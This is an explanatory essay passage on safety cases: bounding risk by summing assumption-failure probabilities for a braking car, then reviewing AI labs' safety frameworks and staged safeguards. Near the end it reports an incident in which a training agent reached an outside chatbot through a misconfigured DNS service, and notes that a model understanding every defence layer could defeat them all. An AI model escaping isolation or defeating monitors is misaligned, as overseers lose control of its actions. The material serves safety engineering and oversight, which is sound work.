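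Numerical confidence levels are useful because decisions often require a comparison. Nobody can tell whether "adequate" confidence in the brakes makes up for weaker confidence in the detector, or whether either is compatible with a limit of one collision in a million hours. The objection to them is that a number based on judgement can look as exact as one based on measurement. A probability bound avoids part of this dispute because it shows how large the risk could be if the estimates that go into it are right, rather than measuring confidence in the whole argument.

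### Adding up the chances that assumptions fail

Harm can happen either while all the assumptions hold or while at least one of them fails:

*P(harm) = P(harm and all assumptions hold) + P(harm and at least one fails)*

The second term cannot be greater than the probability that at least one assumption fails. That probability, in turn, cannot be greater than the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. For n assumptions, this gives:

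*P(harm) ≤ P(harm and all assumptions hold) + P(assumption 1 fails) + ... + P(assumption n fails)*

Suppose the car maker has proved that, when all the assumptions hold, the probability of hitting a pedestrian in an hour of driving is at most one in a million (10⁻⁶). The first term is then at most 10⁻⁶. The proof depends on three assumptions, which fail in a given hour with probability 0.03, 0.001 and 0.02. The total is:

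*0.000001 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.051001*

The proved limit contributes almost nothing to the total. If the maker lowered it a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, the total would fall by about 0.002 per cent. Halving the largest probability, from 0.03 to 0.015, would reduce the total by 29 per cent.

The figure of 0.051 is an upper bound on the probability that the car hits someone in a given hour, not an estimate of it. It counts every failed assumption as a collision, although most people who run near a road never get in front of a car. It also counts an hour twice if two assumptions fail in it. If the three failures were independent, at least one would occur with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.999 × 0.98 = 0.0504. If they overlapped as much as possible, that probability would be 0.03. The bound holds in either case, so the maker does not have to know how the failures are related.

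The maker can get a lower figure by replacing each term with the probability that the assumption fails *and* someone gets hurt. If a fast pedestrian appeared in 3 per cent of hours but only one such hour in 10,000 ended in a collision, that term would fall from 0.03 to 0.000003. But the proof does not cover those hours, so the maker needs separate evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure.

The maker could also weaken the assumption so that it fails less often, but then the car would have to drive more slowly near people.

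The maker could estimate the probabilities by filming the approved streets to measure how fast people move, checking maintenance records for the brakes, and comparing the detector's reports with those of another sensor. If an assumption never fails in n independent test hours, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its chance of failing in any given hour, with 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 0.001 takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million. Both limits assume that future hours will resemble the test hours.

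Other assumptions do not have a frequency. The program in the car either is or is not the one the verifier analysed, so a 1 per cent chance of a mismatch can only be someone's judgement. This probability also does not grow with driving time. Over ten hours, the term for fast pedestrians could grow from 0.03 to 0.3, while the term for the mismatch would stay at 0.01. But if the mismatch exists, it may affect every car the maker has sold.

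Rough estimates can still be useful for deciding what to work on. If the estimate for the brakes were ten times too low, the true value would be 0.01, and the brakes would still contribute less than fast pedestrians or missed detections.

### A one-page case for the braking car

The car maker can put all of this on one page. The details below are invented. As in the earlier example, the car travels at up to 10 metres per second and stops within 15 metres.

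- **Goal:** In an hour of driving, the car hits a pedestrian with probability at most one in a million.
- **Context:** Approved streets with a limit of 36 kilometres per hour, by day and at dusk.
- **Strategy:** Prove the limit in the world model, then add the probability that each assumption fails.
- **Justification:** The sum is valid whether or not the failures are independent.
- **Solution:** The proof, the verifier's output and the version numbers of both programs.

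| | Pedestrian speed | Brakes | Detector | Dry road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | No pedestrian within 25 metres of the car moves faster than 3 metres per second | The car starts to brake within half a second of a report, then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second | The detector reports every pedestrian within 25 metres of the car | The road surface is dry |
| Does the proof use it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
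| Chance of failure in an hour | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 (not counted) |
| Evidence | Film of the approved streets | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Test drives with a second sensor | Weather records |
| Owner | Head of road surveys | Brake engineer | Head of perception | None needed |
| Runtime check | Track the speed of each reported pedestrian | Measure how fast the car slows each time it brakes | Compare the camera's reports with radar | None needed |
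| What falls if it fails | The proof no longer covers that encounter | The proof covers no encounter until someone repairs the brakes | The proof does not cover the missed person, and the braking rule never applies | Nothing |

The last column shows why to check whether the proof uses each assumption. An engineer added "the road surface is dry" as a precaution, but the proof does not need it because the assumption about the brakes already specifies how quickly the car must slow. If the maker counted it anyway, the bound would rise needlessly from 0.051 to 0.151. Because the proof does not assume a dry road, the evidence for the brakes must include wet roads.

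Each verified property also needs a vacuity result and a witness run:

| Verified property | Vacuity result | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in the road ahead, full braking starts within half a second | Not vacuous: the rule fails if "full braking starts" becomes "false", and also if "reports a pedestrian" becomes "true" | The detector reports someone 20 metres ahead, the car stops after 15 metres, and it drives on once the road is clear |
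| In the world model, the car hits a pedestrian with probability at most one in a million per hour | Not vacuous: the assumptions are consistent, and the limit fails if the controller may give any command | Someone steps into the road, and the car stops where it would otherwise have hit them |

A parked car would satisfy both properties, but it could not produce either witness.

This page does not support its goal of a one-in-a-million risk, because the assumptions limit the risk only to about 0.051. A reader who saw only the proof could not know this. The maker has to find better evidence about what happens when the first and third assumptions fail, redesign the car to depend on them less, or withdraw the claim.

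No standard prescribes this form as a whole. The next table shows which parts are established practice and which combine ideas from safety cases and formal verification.

| Field | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, context, strategy, justification, solution, wording of assumptions | GSN | Established practice |
| Evidence for each assumption | GSN, if the engineer restates the assumption as a goal | Established practice |
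| Owner | The "risk owner" in safety engineering, who decides whether to accept a remaining risk | Established practice, applied here to assumptions |
| Runtime check | Dewar's signposts and runtime monitoring | Established practice |
| What falls if it fails | Dewar's test for load-bearing assumptions | Established in planning |
| Whether the proof uses it | Proof cores | Synthesis |
| Vacuity result and witness | Model checking | Synthesis |
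| Sum of failure probabilities beside the proved limit | Elementary probability | Synthesis |

### What AI companies publish about their assumptions

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it, 50 per cent if it addresses it moderately with important gaps, and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard.

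One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions behind its "assurance processes", the measures meant to show that a model will not cause harm even if it could. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent. It acknowledges in its framework that such measures depend on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do, but does not list the assumptions behind any particular measure.

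The companies also scored poorly overall, with totals from 8 to 34 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored only the published frameworks, so a company may have recorded its assumptions internally or in a report on a particular model. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

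Companies have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they argue that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out certain cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety case for controlling a model that might be working against its developer. Feakins and colleagues criticise the wider body of research that includes both. They note that the cyberattack template links evidence directly to a claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it. Without that argument, readers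 can easily miss an assumption.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize such cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but they also base their safety argument on the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made. They recommend identifying hazards early, keeping a log of them and naming the person who accepts each remaining risk.

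This is a fair objection to relying on the final tests alone, but the comparison has limits. Aircraft engineers understand why a stronger blade survives a bird, whereas AI developers often cannot predict how a training decision will change a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Car makers, for example, have the safety integrity levels defined in ISO 26262. The example case from Feakins and colleagues is only an illustration, built from existing research instead of evidence about a particular model.

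In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It published initial guidelines and said it was working on a fuller framework.

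In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 summarised the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it cannot yet count on training alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters. The assumptions a safety case most depends on therefore change from stage to stage, so a case made for one stage does not automatically apply to the next.

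One of these assumptions, that OpenAI's training environment had no route to the internet, failed on 20 September. An agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured service for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

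In the form used for the braking car, "the training environment has no route to the internet" would be an assumption, and the monitoring system would be its runtime check. The entry should also record how long the whole response takes. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people also need time to notice a problem and decide to give that order.

OpenAI's approach is to combine several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. This assumes that the layers won't all fail for the same reason. If four layers each failed one time in ten, independently of one another, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. If a single cause could defeat them all, such as a model that understood how each one worked, they might all fail together one time in ten. A safety case should therefore include evidence that the layers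 do not share a cause of failure.

### Whether a long list hides the important assumptions

A real system may depend on hundreds of assumptions, and a reviewer who must read them all may miss the few that matter. Safety cases in other industries can already be very long, and a complete list of assumptions can make a case look more careful than it is. Reviewers of the Bosch requirements missed a conflict in such a list.

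Most of the list does not need to be on the first page. The maker can leave out assumptions that neither the proof nor the rest of the argument uses, such as the dry road, and rank the others by how much they add to the bound. For the car, the first page would begin with fast pedestrians and missed detections. The full list would still be available to anyone who wanted to check the ranking.

The first page should still include a line for the sum of the small entries. If the maker left out 200 assumptions that each failed with probability 0.0001, it would omit a total of 0.02, as much as the detector contributes. Assumptions whose probability of failure nobody can estimate should also stay on the first page, wherever they fall in the order, because a guess that is too low would move them off it.

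If the list omits an assumption, the bound leaves out a term, and the true risk may be higher than the total. This is a reason to have someone outside the team search for defeaters, and to pay them for finding new ones rather than for approving the list. Every incident that the listed assumptions don't explain should also lead to a new entry. If the car hit a slow-walking pedestrian whom the detector had reported, and the brakes were working normally, the maker would have to look for a missing assumption.
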